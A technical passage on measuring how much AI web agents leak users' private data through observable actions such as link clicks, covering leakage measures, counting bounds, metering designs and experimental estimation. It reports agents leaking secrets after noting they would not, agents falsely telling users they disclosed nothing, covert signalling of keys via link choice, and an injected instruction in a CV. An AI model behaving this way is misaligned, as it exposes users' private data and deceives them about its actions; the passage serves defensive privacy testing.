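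Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. Suppose a secret has two equally likely values, and an agent chooses between two links with probabilities of 51% and 49% for one value and the reverse for the other. Mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, while maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. The larger figure reflects the rise in an observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly, from 50% to 51%.

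The guarantee weakens when the observer already has a good chance of guessing correctly. Multiplying 87.5% by 5.2 gives more than 100%, so a maximal leakage of 2.38 bits places no limit on what the operator can find out about condition 3. If the observer starts with a 50% chance of guessing a fact, one bit is enough to allow certainty, while a maximal leakage of 0.1 bits keeps the chance of a correct guess below 54%. Protecting yes-or-no facts therefore requires a limit of a fraction of a bit, but a limit of several bits may be enough to protect a long random key.

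Maximal leakage can also overstate the danger from a particular observer. The operator whose customers mostly have condition 2 gains only 0.68 bits from the click, while the maximal leakage is 2.38 bits. A designer who knows the observer's prior may reasonably prefer the lower figure, but that figure no longer holds if the log reaches someone else.

### Differential privacy and rare disclosures

All the measures so far average over observations. Differential privacy, a standard developed for publishing statistics from databases, limits each observation separately. In the usual definition, given by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, changing one person's entry may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses. An agent usually holds one user's file, so the version that fits is local differential privacy, which applies the limit to every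 pair of values the secret can take. In a channel matrix, this means that no entry may be more than e^ε times any other entry in its column.

An observation multiplies the odds between two conditions by the ratio of their entries in the observation's column, so the limit on this ratio also limits how far the odds can move. With e^ε = 4, whichever link the agent follows can change the odds between conditions 3 and 5 by at most a factor of four, whatever the operator believed beforehand. Even odds, for example, can become at most four to one. With ε = 0, all the rows are identical and the agent satisfies noninterference.

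The shop agent does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, because the column for link 3 contains both 0.6 and 0. A noisy agent could satisfy it by sometimes following the wrong link. Suppose it never uses the general link, follows the matching link with probability 4/11 and follows each of the other seven with probability 1/11. Entries in the same column then differ by at most a factor of four, so ε is about 1.39. An operator who sees a click on link 3 would give condition 3 a probability of 36%.

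Differential privacy implies a limit on min-entropy leakage. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues proved that, for every prior, the leakage about one individual is at most log₂ e^ε, or about 1.44ε bits. For the noisy agent, that is 2 bits. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, later tightened the limit to

log₂(v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)),

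where v is the number of possible values and all of them are equally likely. With eight conditions, this gives log₂(32/11), or 1.54 bits, which is exactly what the noisy agent leaks. These limits apply to one entry at a time. For a whole database, the limit is the tighter figure multiplied by the number of people in it, and the same calculation applies to the facts in a user's profile. Ten yes-or-no facts, each protected with ε = 1, could together leak up to 5.5 of their 10 bits.

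The converse is false. An agent that follows the matching link in only one session out of a thousand, and the general link in all the others, has a mutual information of 0.003 bits and a maximal leakage of 0.010 bits. If a million people each use it once, it will still reveal the exact condition of about a thousand of them. Averages give little weight to a rare observation, however much it reveals. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) constructs channels in which mutual information approaches zero while ε grows without limit.

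Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Issa and colleagues state openly that their measure suits a designer who can tolerate a disclosing event if it is sufficiently unlikely. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) argues that this may be inadequate in fields such as healthcare, and proposes measuring each observation on its own. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) gives a formula equivalent to

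log₂(max p(y|x) / p(y)),

where p(y) is the overall probability of observation y. For the agent that rarely discloses, a click on link 3 scores log₂(0.001 / 0.000125) = 3 bits, and a click on the general link scores 0. A tester can then report that the agent leaks the entire secret in 0.1% of sessions and nothing in the rest. A strict guarantee would require every possible observation to stay below the limit. This measure depends on the prior. As Issa and colleagues show, taking the worst case over all priors as well as all observations leads back to local differential privacy.

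The strictness of differential privacy also has drawbacks. It puts the agent that discloses in 60% of sessions in the same category as the one that discloses in 0.1%, because neither has a finite ε. The noisy agent does have a finite ε, but it visits products for the wrong condition in 64% of sessions. An agent on this page could do better by always taking the general link, which completes the task with ε = 0, but many real tasks have no equivalent link.

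### Matching the measure to the question

The four agents above show how much the choice of measure can matter. All the figures assume eight equally likely conditions, so min-entropy leakage equals maximal leakage.

| Agent | Chance of guessing the condition after the click | Mutual information | Maximal leakage | Most revealing click | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop agent | 65% | 1.80 bits | 2.38 bits | 3 bits | No finite value |
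| Reveals only condition 3 | 25% | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | No finite value |
| Noisy agent | 36% | 0.27 bits | 1.54 bits | 1.54 bits | 1.39 |
| Discloses once in 1,000 sessions | 12.6% | 0.003 bits | 0.010 bits | 3 bits | No finite value |

The noisy agent leaks less than the agent that reveals only condition 3 if the tester uses mutual information, and more if the tester uses maximal leakage. The noisy agent is the safest of the four if the tester judges agents by the worst thing that can happen to one user.

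Mutual information is most useful for studying rates over many observations or comparing versions of an agent during development, but it is a poor basis for a promise to an individual user. When the observer will act on a single guess and the tester can justify a prior, min-entropy leakage measures the risk directly. The report should then give the observer's chances of guessing correctly before and after seeing the agent's behaviour, alongside the leakage in bits. Maximal leakage is the better default when the tester knows neither the observer's prior nor their purpose, as is usual when an agent browses the open web. The counting bound gives an upper limit on maximal leakage without requiring any probabilities.

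If disclosing a fact could seriously harm someone, as with a stigmatised condition, the tester should measure that fact separately with g-leakage and report the share of affected users whom the agent exposes. If even one disclosure would be unacceptable, the tester should report the leakage of the most revealing observation and how often it occurs. If the guarantee has to hold for every prior, the tester should report ε instead.

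## Bounding leakage by counting what can be observed

The measures described so far require the channel matrix, which depends on how a particular agent behaves. A tester can set an upper limit on leakage without the matrix by counting the observations that the observer could tell apart. If there are N, at most log₂ N bits can leak. This bound holds for any model, any prior and any instructions in the agent's context, so it does not rely on what the agent says about its own conduct. Shahriar and colleagues recorded 1,383 sessions in which the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, and it leaked the secret in 784 of them.

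### Why the count limits the leak

Suppose two people are trying to guess the user's medical condition. The shop's operator sees which of the nine links the agent follows. The other person can't see the agent's choice, so they pick one of the nine links at random and make the guess that the operator would make after a click on that link. Whatever the agent does, the random pick matches the real click one time in nine, and when it does, both people make the same guess. If the operator is right 65% of the time, the other person is therefore right at least a ninth as often, or about 7.2% of the time.

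The click can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most nine, so it leaks at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The same argument works for any number N of possible observations and for any fact related to the secret, so maximal leakage is at most log₂ N. The formula for maximal leakage gives the same bound, because it sums one entry from each of the N columns and no entry exceeds 1.

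Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, so the bound applies to it too. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a direct proof. The mutual information between the secret and the observation is at most the observation's entropy, which is at most log₂ N when there are N possible observations.

Issa and colleagues show that a deterministic system reaches the bound if every observation can occur, but other systems can leak far less. A login page that accepts or rejects a guess has two possible responses, so it can leak at most one bit. For a random 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the mutual information at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, because the guess is almost certainly wrong. The mutual information would be one bit only if the guess had an even chance of being right.

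Counting the possible observations limits the average leakage over them, but it does not limit how much the most revealing one leaks, and it places no limit on ε. For example, if the login page accepts the guess, the observer learns all 64 bits of the password.

### When the bound exceeds the secret

Leakage cannot exceed the size of the secret either. A choice among nine links can leak up to 3.17 bits, but a secret with eight equally likely conditions contains only 3, so counting the links does not rule out a click that reveals the condition completely. If the agent has also read a random 64-bit access key, a click on the same page can raise the operator's chance of guessing the key from about 1 in 18 quintillion to at most 1 in 2 quintillion. This limit holds even if someone has altered the agent to signal the key through its choice of link.

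The number of possible observations rises quickly once an agent takes several steps or writes its own text:

| What the observer can distinguish | Number of observations | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Which of nine links the agent follows | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Twenty steps, with 30 links or a stop at each | 31²⁰ | 99 bits |
| The order in which the agent visits 70 known domains | 70! | 332 bits |
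| A web address of 100 characters, each from a set of 64 | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 bits |

The figure of 99 bits is slightly too high because it includes sequences in which the agent stops and then carries on. Without those, the figure is 98.2 bits. Either bound is useful for a random 128-bit key, since an observer would still have at most about one chance in 500 million of guessing it. For a 64-bit key, the bound stops being useful at the thirteenth step.

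The research agents that Jeong and colleagues studied visited at least 70 domains for each question. Even if a network provider already knew which 70 domains an agent would visit, the order of the visits could in principle carry 332 bits. A web address that the agent writes freely is worse, because each character can carry six bits. To get a useful bound, a developer would have to restrict the agent to links already on the page.

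Counting the possible observations cannot rule out the leak of a yes-or-no fact unless the observer sees the same thing whatever the agent does, because two distinguishable outcomes can carry one bit, which is enough to reveal the fact.

Counting also requires an assumption about how precisely the observer can measure time, because with unlimited precision the number of possible observations is infinite. Issa and colleagues analyse a remedy in which a system holds its packets and releases them at fixed intervals, up to m at a time. Each interval then has m + 1 possible outcomes, so the system leaks at most log₂(m + 1) bits per interval. An agent that sent up to three identical requests once a minute would leak at most 2 bits a minute.

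For the same average delay, batching packets leaked 1.5 nats per arriving packet, compared with 2 nats when each packet was delayed by a random amount. The chance that batching would have to drop packets in an interval was roughly one in a trillion.

### Links as a tree

The links that an agent can follow form a tree. The starting page is the root, each option on a page is a branch, and each complete session is a path from the root to a leaf, so the number of leaves is the number of possible observations. If each page has at most b options, including stopping, and the agent takes at most d steps, the tree has at most bᵈ leaves and the agent leaks at most d log₂ b bits. Halving the maximum number of steps halves this bound, but halving the maximum number of options per page lowers it by only one bit per step.

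Real websites are less regular, and counting their leaves directly gives a lower figure than multiplying the largest number of choices at each step. Suppose a shop's front page leads to three sections, one with 100 products and two with 2 products each. If the agent must choose one product, there are 104 possible sessions, or 6.7 bits. Multiplying the three sections by the 100 products in the largest one would give 300 sessions, or 8.2 bits.

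An operator can also decide which page to show next after seeing each click. The bound still holds, because each sequence of earlier clicks leads to its own branch of the tree. If the agent never chooses among more than 30 links and a stop, and never takes more than 20 steps, the operator can extract at most 99 bits, however the pages are arranged. The developer has to enforce those limits because the operator controls the pages. A page with 1,000 links and the option to stop can leak about 10 bits in a single click.

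Adaptive pages can bring the actual leakage closer to the bound. In *Games for Security under Adaptive Adversaries*, Antonopoulos and Terauchi give the example of a program that reveals one binary digit of a secret per query, at a position the observer chooses. An observer who asks for every digit in turn recovers the whole secret. A login check also gives one of two answers, so counting the outcomes of one step cannot distinguish it from this program.

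Köpf and Basin model an attack by expressing the observer's remaining uncertainty about the secret as a function of the number of interactions. If there are 31 options at each step, the observer still has at least 128 − 4.95n bits of uncertainty about a random 128-bit key after n steps.

A tester cannot try every adaptive sequence of pages. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) prove in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* that an observer with unlimited queries can learn as much from a list fixed in advance as from choosing each query adaptively. With limited queries, the fixed list may have to be longer, by a factor of at most the number of different queries available. But their proof assumes that each answer depends only on the secret and the current query. An agent remembers earlier pages, so a test with fixed pages could miss a leak that an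 adaptive website would find.

### The data-processing inequality

We can bound leakage by counting what leaves the agent or by limiting what enters it. If an agent's output depends on a secret only through the agent's internal state, the output cannot reveal more about the secret than the state does. This is the data-processing inequality. Issa and colleagues prove that it holds for maximal leakage, so the leakage from secret to output is no larger than either the leakage from secret to state or the leakage from state to output.

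The inequality also means that analysing a log cannot extract more information than the log contains. Similarly, *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (Wu, Wagner and Suh, 2020) shows that adding independent randomness to an output cannot increase leakage. It also proves that, under conditions covering most timing and power side channels, the best protection for a given overhead needs to mix at most two deterministic schemes. For a web agent, this suggests that making several choices look identical to the observer may work better than adding random clicks, although the proof assumes an observer who cannot influence the system.

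*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that can limit what its main agent learns from a document. A separate, isolated model reads the document and can reply only in a set format, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. If the main agent's only access to the user's file is one yes-or-no reply, and its questions do not depend on the file's contents, it can leak at most one bit about the file, even over 20 steps whose link tree would allow 99 bits.

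### A meter for reading and sending

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring both what an agent reads and what it sends. L3M is a software system from Amazon for running agents. Its current version restricts which files and networks an agent can use but does not limit information flow. Appendix C describes an unimplemented design for doing so.

In this design, private data carries labels such as "payroll". For each label, the system counts the bytes of data the agent has read with that label and the bytes it has sent while holding any of that data. Every outgoing byte counts in full towards every label the agent holds, because any byte could encode a secret. The agent cannot leak more payroll data than it has read, by the data-processing inequality, or more than it has sent, so the leak is at most the smaller total. An agent that reads 64 private bytes and then sends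 two requests of 50 bytes each has leaked at most 64 bytes. Applying the limit to each request separately would give a total of 100 bytes.

The design also splits the work between a private agent, which holds the secrets but has no network access, and a public agent, which has network access but no secrets. The private agent first sends the public agent a short brief. The public agent researches the task and returns a list of N options, and the private agent replies with the number of the chosen option. That reply carries at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for up to 256 options, however much the private agent has read.

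On the shop page, the public agent could list the nine links and the private agent could choose one. Whatever the public agent did next, it could reveal only what was in the initial brief and that choice, which carries at most 3.17 bits. Each further question would add another choice. The public agent must also understand the options on its own. If their wording came from the private data, the system would have to count it as ordinary text.

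The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Eisenach and colleagues explicitly assume the data-processing inequality in their proposed proofs. All data entering or leaving an agent must pass through the meter, including messages between agents and files that an agent saves and reads later. If data matches no labelling rule, the system treats it as private. It does not count material from its own trusted parts, such as the system prompt and the clock, so those must not contain secrets.

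A meter that counts bytes has two further weaknesses for indirect channels. First, it is coarse. A 64-byte limit allows 512 bits, so it would not protect a medical condition worth 3 bits. Second, it misses silence and timing. An agent that does not visit the shop sends it no bytes, so the formula would put the leakage at zero even when the missing visit is evidence about the user's file. The private agent would have to answer on a fixed schedule to keep its delays from revealing anything.

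### Adding leakage over steps and sessions

Counting bounds are easy to combine, because the numbers of possible observations multiply and their logarithms add. Two visits to the nine-link page have 81 possible outcomes, which gives a bound of 6.34 bits, and five visits have 59,049, which gives 15.8 bits. Measured leakage is harder to combine, because later visits may repeat information the observer already has.

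Suppose the original shop agent visits five times for the same user, and each choice is independent of the others once the file is fixed. The agent takes the general link every time in only about 1% of cases, and in the rest at least one click identifies the condition. The average remaining uncertainty about the condition is therefore about 0.03 bits, so the five visits together leak 2.97 bits of mutual information. Adding up the single-visit figures would give 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, three times as much as the secret holds. Adding also overstates maximal leakage, giving 11.9 bits when the true value is 2.99.

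Nine bits would be the right answer if five different users with unrelated conditions had each made one visit. Their conditions together hold 15 bits, and each visit reveals something new. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage also adds up exactly in such cases.

For repeated sessions with one user, the sum of the per-session leakages is still a valid upper limit as long as the sessions are independent once the secret is fixed. This limit is most useful when each leak is small compared with the secret. For example, the agent that discloses the condition once in 1,000 sessions has a maximal leakage of about 0.010 bits per session. Over 100 such sessions with the same user, the sum is 1.01 bits and the true leakage is 0.74 bits.

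An agent with a memory can break this rule. Suppose it chooses between two links at random on its first visit. On its second visit, it follows the same link if the user has a certain condition and the other link if not. Each visit alone reveals nothing, because both links are equally likely whatever the file contains, but the two visits together reveal whether the user has the condition. A tester who measured each visit separately would get a total of zero and miss a leak of one bit. Memory can also reduce leakage. If the original shop agent always repeated its first choice, five visits would leak no more than one.

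Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, give a rule that covers such dependence. They were studying analysts who choose each new test of a dataset after seeing the results of earlier tests, much as a website operator might choose the next page after seeing a click. If step i leaks at most kᵢ bits whatever happened in the earlier steps, the maximal leakage of all n steps together is at most

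k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ.

The limit must hold for every possible history. In the two-visit example, the first click leaks nothing, but the second leaks one bit once the operator knows the first, so the correct sum is 0 + 1 bits.

The rule applies within a session or across several, as long as the total includes every observation the observer can link to the same secret. Anyone setting a leakage budget has to decide what period the total covers.

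### Why program analysis does not tighten the bound

For ordinary software, counting the possible outputs can give a much lower bound on leakage than the output format alone. Smith's program that outputs the last five bits of a 32-bit secret may store the result as a 32-bit number, a format that would allow up to 32 bits of leakage. Software that analyses the code can establish that only 32 different outputs are possible, which lowers the bound to 5 bits. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes how such tools treat part of a program as a channel and use a constraint solver to count its distinct outputs. Researchers have applied the technique to programs with tens of thousands of lines of C.

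Even when the count of possible outputs is exact, the bound it gives may exceed the average leak. *NIFuzz* (2025), a study on estimating leakage with automatically generated inputs, gives an example of a program with four possible outputs, which can leak at most 2 bits but has a mutual information of only 0.5 bits.

The technique is of little use for a language model because almost no output is impossible. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the final step in calculating what comes next gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. An analysis of possible outputs would therefore include every link on the page and every address the agent could write, which is the same set the developer started with. Some settings discard unlikely tokens, but which ones depends on the whole text and on billions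 of weights, and the analysis would have to work this out for every secret and every page.

Tracking which inputs affect which outputs does not solve the problem either, since any token the model reads may influence anything it writes later. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* cautiously treats each reply as if it depended on everything the model had read. This lets the system block direct disclosure of private data, but an observer can still make inferences from the order of the agent's tool calls. Preventing that too would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something private.

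Štorek and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They make small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and estimate how much information about those changes reaches the next token. In an example with a recruitment agent, they attribute 82 bits of influence to a malicious instruction in an applicant's CV and 27 bits to the employer's criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that their estimate is an upper limit for sufficiently small changes around one prompt, under certain mathematical assumptions. Replacing one medical condition with another is too large a change for the proof to cover. The method can therefore help locate an influential passage, but it cannot guarantee a limit on what the shop's operator learns.

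*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) separates an agent's scripts, whose possible actions standard tools can work out, from its language model, which a program cannot analyse. For the model, Metere proposes a gate that checks each tool call against a list of D permitted kinds of action and refuses everything else. The gate's result has D + 1 possible values, including refusal, so it carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits per call, or about 3.5 bits for ten kinds of action. This limit covers only the kind of action, so a permitted web request could still carry 600 bits in an address that the model writes.

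## Estimating leakage from experiments

Counting gives an upper bound for every agent, but a particular agent may leak far less. To measure its leakage, a tester has to run it many times and estimate its channel matrix from what the observer would see.

### Running the experiment

Most of the following steps come from the design that Shahriar and colleagues used, adapted to the shop page with nine links.

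1. Write one file for each of the eight conditions and keep everything else in the files the same. The file's address must not name the condition, so that the agent can learn it only by reading the file.
2. Check that every link completes the task, so that the agent never has to follow a revealing one.
3. Run the agent repeatedly with each file, and also with no file as a baseline. Use a fresh browser profile each time and shuffle the links, so that a habit of choosing the first one does not look like a preference for a product.
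4. Take the agent's choice from the website's log. The agent's own account is unreliable. In about a third of the sessions that leaked, the agents in the study told the user that they had disclosed nothing.
5. For each condition, divide the number of sessions in which the agent followed each link by the total number of sessions with that condition. The results are the estimated entries of the channel matrix.
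6. Choose a prior, compute the leakage, correct it for bias and attach a confidence interval.

Rare conditions need as many sessions as common ones, because the tester can apply any prior to the finished matrix. Running the conditions in mixed order also helps. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model halfway through, the change could look like an effect of the secret.

Some sessions produce no click. Shahriar and colleagues reran sessions that crashed or never reached the page, which made up between 2.3% and 19.4% of attempts, depending on the model, but kept those in which the agent reached the page and chose nothing. Before discarding failed sessions, a tester should check whether they are more common under some conditions than others, since an operator might learn something from the absence of a visit.

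Their main score is the percentage of sessions in which the agent takes the option matching its secret, minus the percentage in which it takes that option without knowing the secret. This score is easy to interpret, but it counts only matching choices. If an agent followed link 4 for condition 3, link 5 for condition 4 and so on, it would never match, but an operator who knew the pattern could identify the condition every time. The pattern would be visible in the full matrix.

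### Why small samples exaggerate leakage

Suppose an agent ignores the file and picks one of the nine links at random. The rows of its true matrix are identical, so it leaks nothing. But after ten sessions in each condition, the rows of the estimated matrix will differ by chance. Any difference between rows makes the estimated mutual information positive, and it can never be negative, so these errors do not cancel out. For this agent, the estimate averages about 0.6 bits.

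*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average. With K possible outcomes and n samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. Mutual information equals the entropy of the secret plus the entropy of the observation, minus the entropy of the two together. The combined entropy has the most possible outcomes and therefore the largest shortfall, and subtracting a number that is too low gives a result that is too high. For r secrets and s observations, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives a net error of about

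(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n) nats.

The Miller-Madow correction subtracts this amount. On the shop page it is 7 × 8 / (2n) nats, or about 40/n bits. For the agent that ignores the file, the average results are:

| Sessions per condition | Total sessions | Simple estimate | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.615 bits | 0.505 bits | 0.110 bits |
| 100 | 800 | 0.051 bits | 0.050 bits | 0.001 bits |
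| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.005 bits | 0.005 bits | 0.000 bits |

The correction is only approximate, and with 80 sessions it leaves a noticeable error. It can also subtract too much. The original shop agent follows only the matching link or the general one, so 56 of the 72 entries in its matrix are zero and cannot contribute chance differences. With 80 sessions, the simple estimate for this agent averages 1.84 bits, only about 0.04 above the true figure of 1.8, and subtracting 0.505 bits would reduce it to 1.33. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of the correction that counts only combinations that can occur. It also reports that LeakWatch, an established tool for estimating leakage, calculated the bias incorrectly when the tester already knew the prior.

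Estimates of min-entropy leakage have a larger bias, because they use the highest entry in each column and chance pushes the highest entry up. With 80 sessions of the agent that ignores the file, the operator's estimated chance of guessing the condition would average 30%. The true chance is 12.5%, so the agent would appear to leak about 1.25 bits.

A tester may only want to know whether there is any leakage. Bâ describes a standard test for this. Without leakage, 2n times the simple estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. For 800 sessions on the shop page, an estimate above 0.067 bits would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 80 sessions the approximation is poor, because there is only about one session for each entry in the matrix. The tester can instead shuffle the condition labels among the recorded sessions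 many times and recompute the estimate each time, which shows how large the estimate tends to be when there is no leakage.

### How many sessions a test needs

Even after a bias correction, an estimate varies from one experiment to the next. For the original shop agent, about 95% of estimates would fall within 0.3 bits of the average with 80 sessions, and within 0.1 bits with 800. Biondi and colleagues give a formula for this interval. Shahriar and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing 3,000 new samples from the recorded sessions, with repetition, and recalculating the score for each. They reported the range containing the middle 95% of scores.

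The bootstrap can give false confidence when every session has the same result, because every bootstrap sample is identical and the confidence interval has zero width. If an agent leaks in none of 15 sessions, its true leak rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If an agent discloses the condition once in 1,000 sessions on average, an experiment needs about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of observing a disclosure.

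The number of sessions needed also grows with the number of possible observations. Suppose an agent ignores the file and picks links at random, and the tester wants the simple estimate to be at most 0.1 bits too high on average. If the agent visits the shop page once, there are nine possible outcomes and the tester needs about 400 sessions. With two visits there are 81 outcomes and the tester needs about 4,000 sessions, and with five there are 59,049 outcomes and the tester needs about 3 million.

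These figures cover only the bias. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a number of sessions that is enough for a stated accuracy whatever the matrix contains. This number grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries. For the shop page's 72 entries, guaranteeing an estimate within half a bit at 95% confidence would take about 127,000 sessions. Most agents would need far fewer, but a tester cannot know that in advance without making assumptions.

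The simple estimate is useless when almost every session is unique. If the log records timing to the millisecond, no two sessions may look alike, so each observation appears in the data under only one condition. The estimate will then be 3 bits, the size of the entire secret, even for an agent that ignores the file.

Corrections do not solve this problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which measured information inside neural networks, found that with sparse data the Miller-Madow correction gave impossible negative values, as low as −3.2 bits. Three other corrections gave plausible-looking results, but when nearly all samples were different, their estimates stayed within 0.07 bits of the maximum, as the uncorrected estimate did.

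A tester can reduce the number of possible observations by merging them, for example by recording only the first link the agent follows. By the data-processing inequality, merging can hide leakage but cannot create it. Biondi and colleagues suggest also reducing the work by analysing the predictable parts of a system exactly and sampling only the rest. For an agent, a tester could work out the behaviour of its scripts from their code and run experiments only on the language model's choices.

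### Training a guesser

When the observation space is large, a tester can train a guesser instead of estimating the matrix. A guesser is a program that takes an observation and outputs the most likely value of the secret. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) shows that, with enough data, the error rate of certain machine-learning methods approaches the lowest rate any observer could achieve. The tester trains the guesser on part of the data, such as 75% of the sessions, and measures its accuracy on the rest, so that the guesser can't score well just by memorising its training data.

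This accuracy estimates the observer's chance of guessing correctly after the observation, so the tester can use it to compute min-entropy leakage without the matrix. On the shop page, an accuracy of 65% would give the true figure of 2.38 bits.

A frequency-based guesser falls back on the prior for any observation missing from its examples. A nearest-neighbour guesser finds the most similar recorded observation and guesses the secret that produced it. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, Cherubin and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour guesser needed 333 examples to come within 5% of the correct error rate, compared with 35,016 for the frequency-based guesser. Each secret in that system tended to produce outputs that were close together. In a system with randomly generated probabilities, both methods needed 10,070 examples. Their tool, F-BLEAU, therefore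 runs both kinds of guesser and uses whichever converges faster.

They also tested F-BLEAU on real location data from San Francisco, with random noise added for privacy. There were 400 possible true locations and 115,600 possible reported ones. At one noise setting, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits, while leakiEst, an older tool based on frequencies, estimated 2.59.

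To apply this method to an agent, the tester has to define what makes two sessions similar, such as shared web domains or similar gaps between requests. A poor definition could lead to more wrong guesses.

### Fano's inequality

A guesser's accuracy also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state the inequality for M equally likely values. If A is the probability of a correct guess, it can be rearranged as

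I(X;Y) ≥ A log₂ M − 1.

The observer starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty about the secret and needs information that removes most of that uncertainty to guess correctly most of the time. By the data-processing inequality, the observation contains at least as much information about the secret as the guess does.

On the shop page, an accuracy of 65% means the agent leaks at least 0.65 × 3 − 1 = 0.95 bits. The true figure is 1.8 bits, so the bound is valid but loose. The tester should also allow for error in the measured accuracy. With 800 test sessions, the 95% interval is about 62% to 68%, and the lower end gives a bound of 0.86 bits.

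This version is useless for a yes-or-no fact, because log₂ 2 is 1 and the result is never above zero. The full inequality is

I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1),

where e is the error rate and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. It raises the bound for the shop page to 1.08 bits. For a yes-or-no fact it becomes 1 − h(e), so an accuracy of 54% shows a leak of at least 0.005 bits.

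Both formulas assume that the values are equally likely. If half of the customers have condition 2, a guesser that always answers "condition 2" is right 50% of the time without looking at the log. The simpler formula would then give a leak of 0.5 bits when there is none. A tester can avoid this by planting each value equally often.

The number of samples also limits how much leakage an experiment can prove. McAllester (2018) proves in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the probabilities involved, a reliable lower bound from N samples cannot grow faster than the logarithm of N. In the version in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), an experiment with 1,000 samples can prove at most about 10 bits of leakage.

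A tester who generates the secrets can avoid this limit, because the tester knows how likely each secret was. Suppose the tester plants a different 64-bit key in each of ten sessions, choosing each at random with all keys equally likely, and the guesser recovers all ten. The guesser's true accuracy is then at least 74% with 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality gives a leak of at least 46 bits per session.

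### What success and failure prove

A guesser that beats chance on new sessions proves that the agent's behaviour depends on the secret, but failing to beat chance doesn't rule out a leak, because the guesser may just be bad. Cherubin and colleagues built a system with two secrets, one of which always produces an even number and the other an odd number. Anyone who knew the rule could identify the secret every time. A nearest-neighbour guesser relies on neighbouring numbers, which belong to the other secret, and some versions did worse than random guessing over a range of sample sizes. Cherubin and colleagues cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no guesser is best for every system.

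A statistical test can also miss a leak when the data are limited. Cherubin and colleagues re-examined a privacy flaw in European electronic passports, whose response times let an attacker recognise a passport seen before. They used about 1,000 timings recorded after researchers added a delay to hide the difference in response times. For two of the four sets of passports, leakiEst found no significant evidence of leakage, while F-BLEAU's guesser was right 51% and 54% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%. Cherubin and colleagues count both as working attacks. The 54% result is reasonable evidence of a leak, but a guesser with no information could easily score 51% on a sample of that size. F-BLEAU does not calculate confidence intervals.

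An average over all secrets can also hide a serious leak about one of them. With the agent that reveals only condition 3, a guesser picks the right condition out of eight just 25% of the time, but it can always tell condition 3 apart from any one other condition. *Bayes Security* (2020) proposes measuring leakage by the pair of secrets that is easiest to tell apart, and suggests estimating this with tools such as F-BLEAU. For the shop page, this means checking 28 pairs of conditions.

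A real observer may guess better than the tester. A large website could train on millions of sessions, or keep its logs and analyse them years later with better methods. A low score therefore applies only to the guessers that the tester tried, while the counting bound applies to every observer who sees the same log.

Estimates also become outdated when the agent changes. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' scenarios, about the user's bank balance, the leakage score was 85 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same pages and instructions. A developer should therefore repeat the measurement after each update to the model, its instructions or the software that runs it.

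### Scores that do not convert to bits

Many attack studies report scores that a reader cannot turn into bits. A common one is F1, which combines the share of a guesser's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If half the users have some trait, a guesser that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.67 without learning anything. A table of guesses against true values would let a reader calculate the leakage.

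Jeong and colleagues measured how similar their reconstructed prompts were to the originals, and recovered up to 19 of 32 user traits over several sessions. A similarity score of 73% does not show how many other prompts would have matched equally well. The traits may be correlated, and some may be easy to guess without observing any traffic. Estimating the leakage in bits would require a test on a fixed sample of prompts.

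### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect leakage to the number of attempts an attacker needs. They studied people attacking chat models, and defined leakage as the mutual information between what one reply reveals and whether the attack succeeds. If each query leaks I bits, they claim that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

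log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. Doubling the leakage would halve this number.

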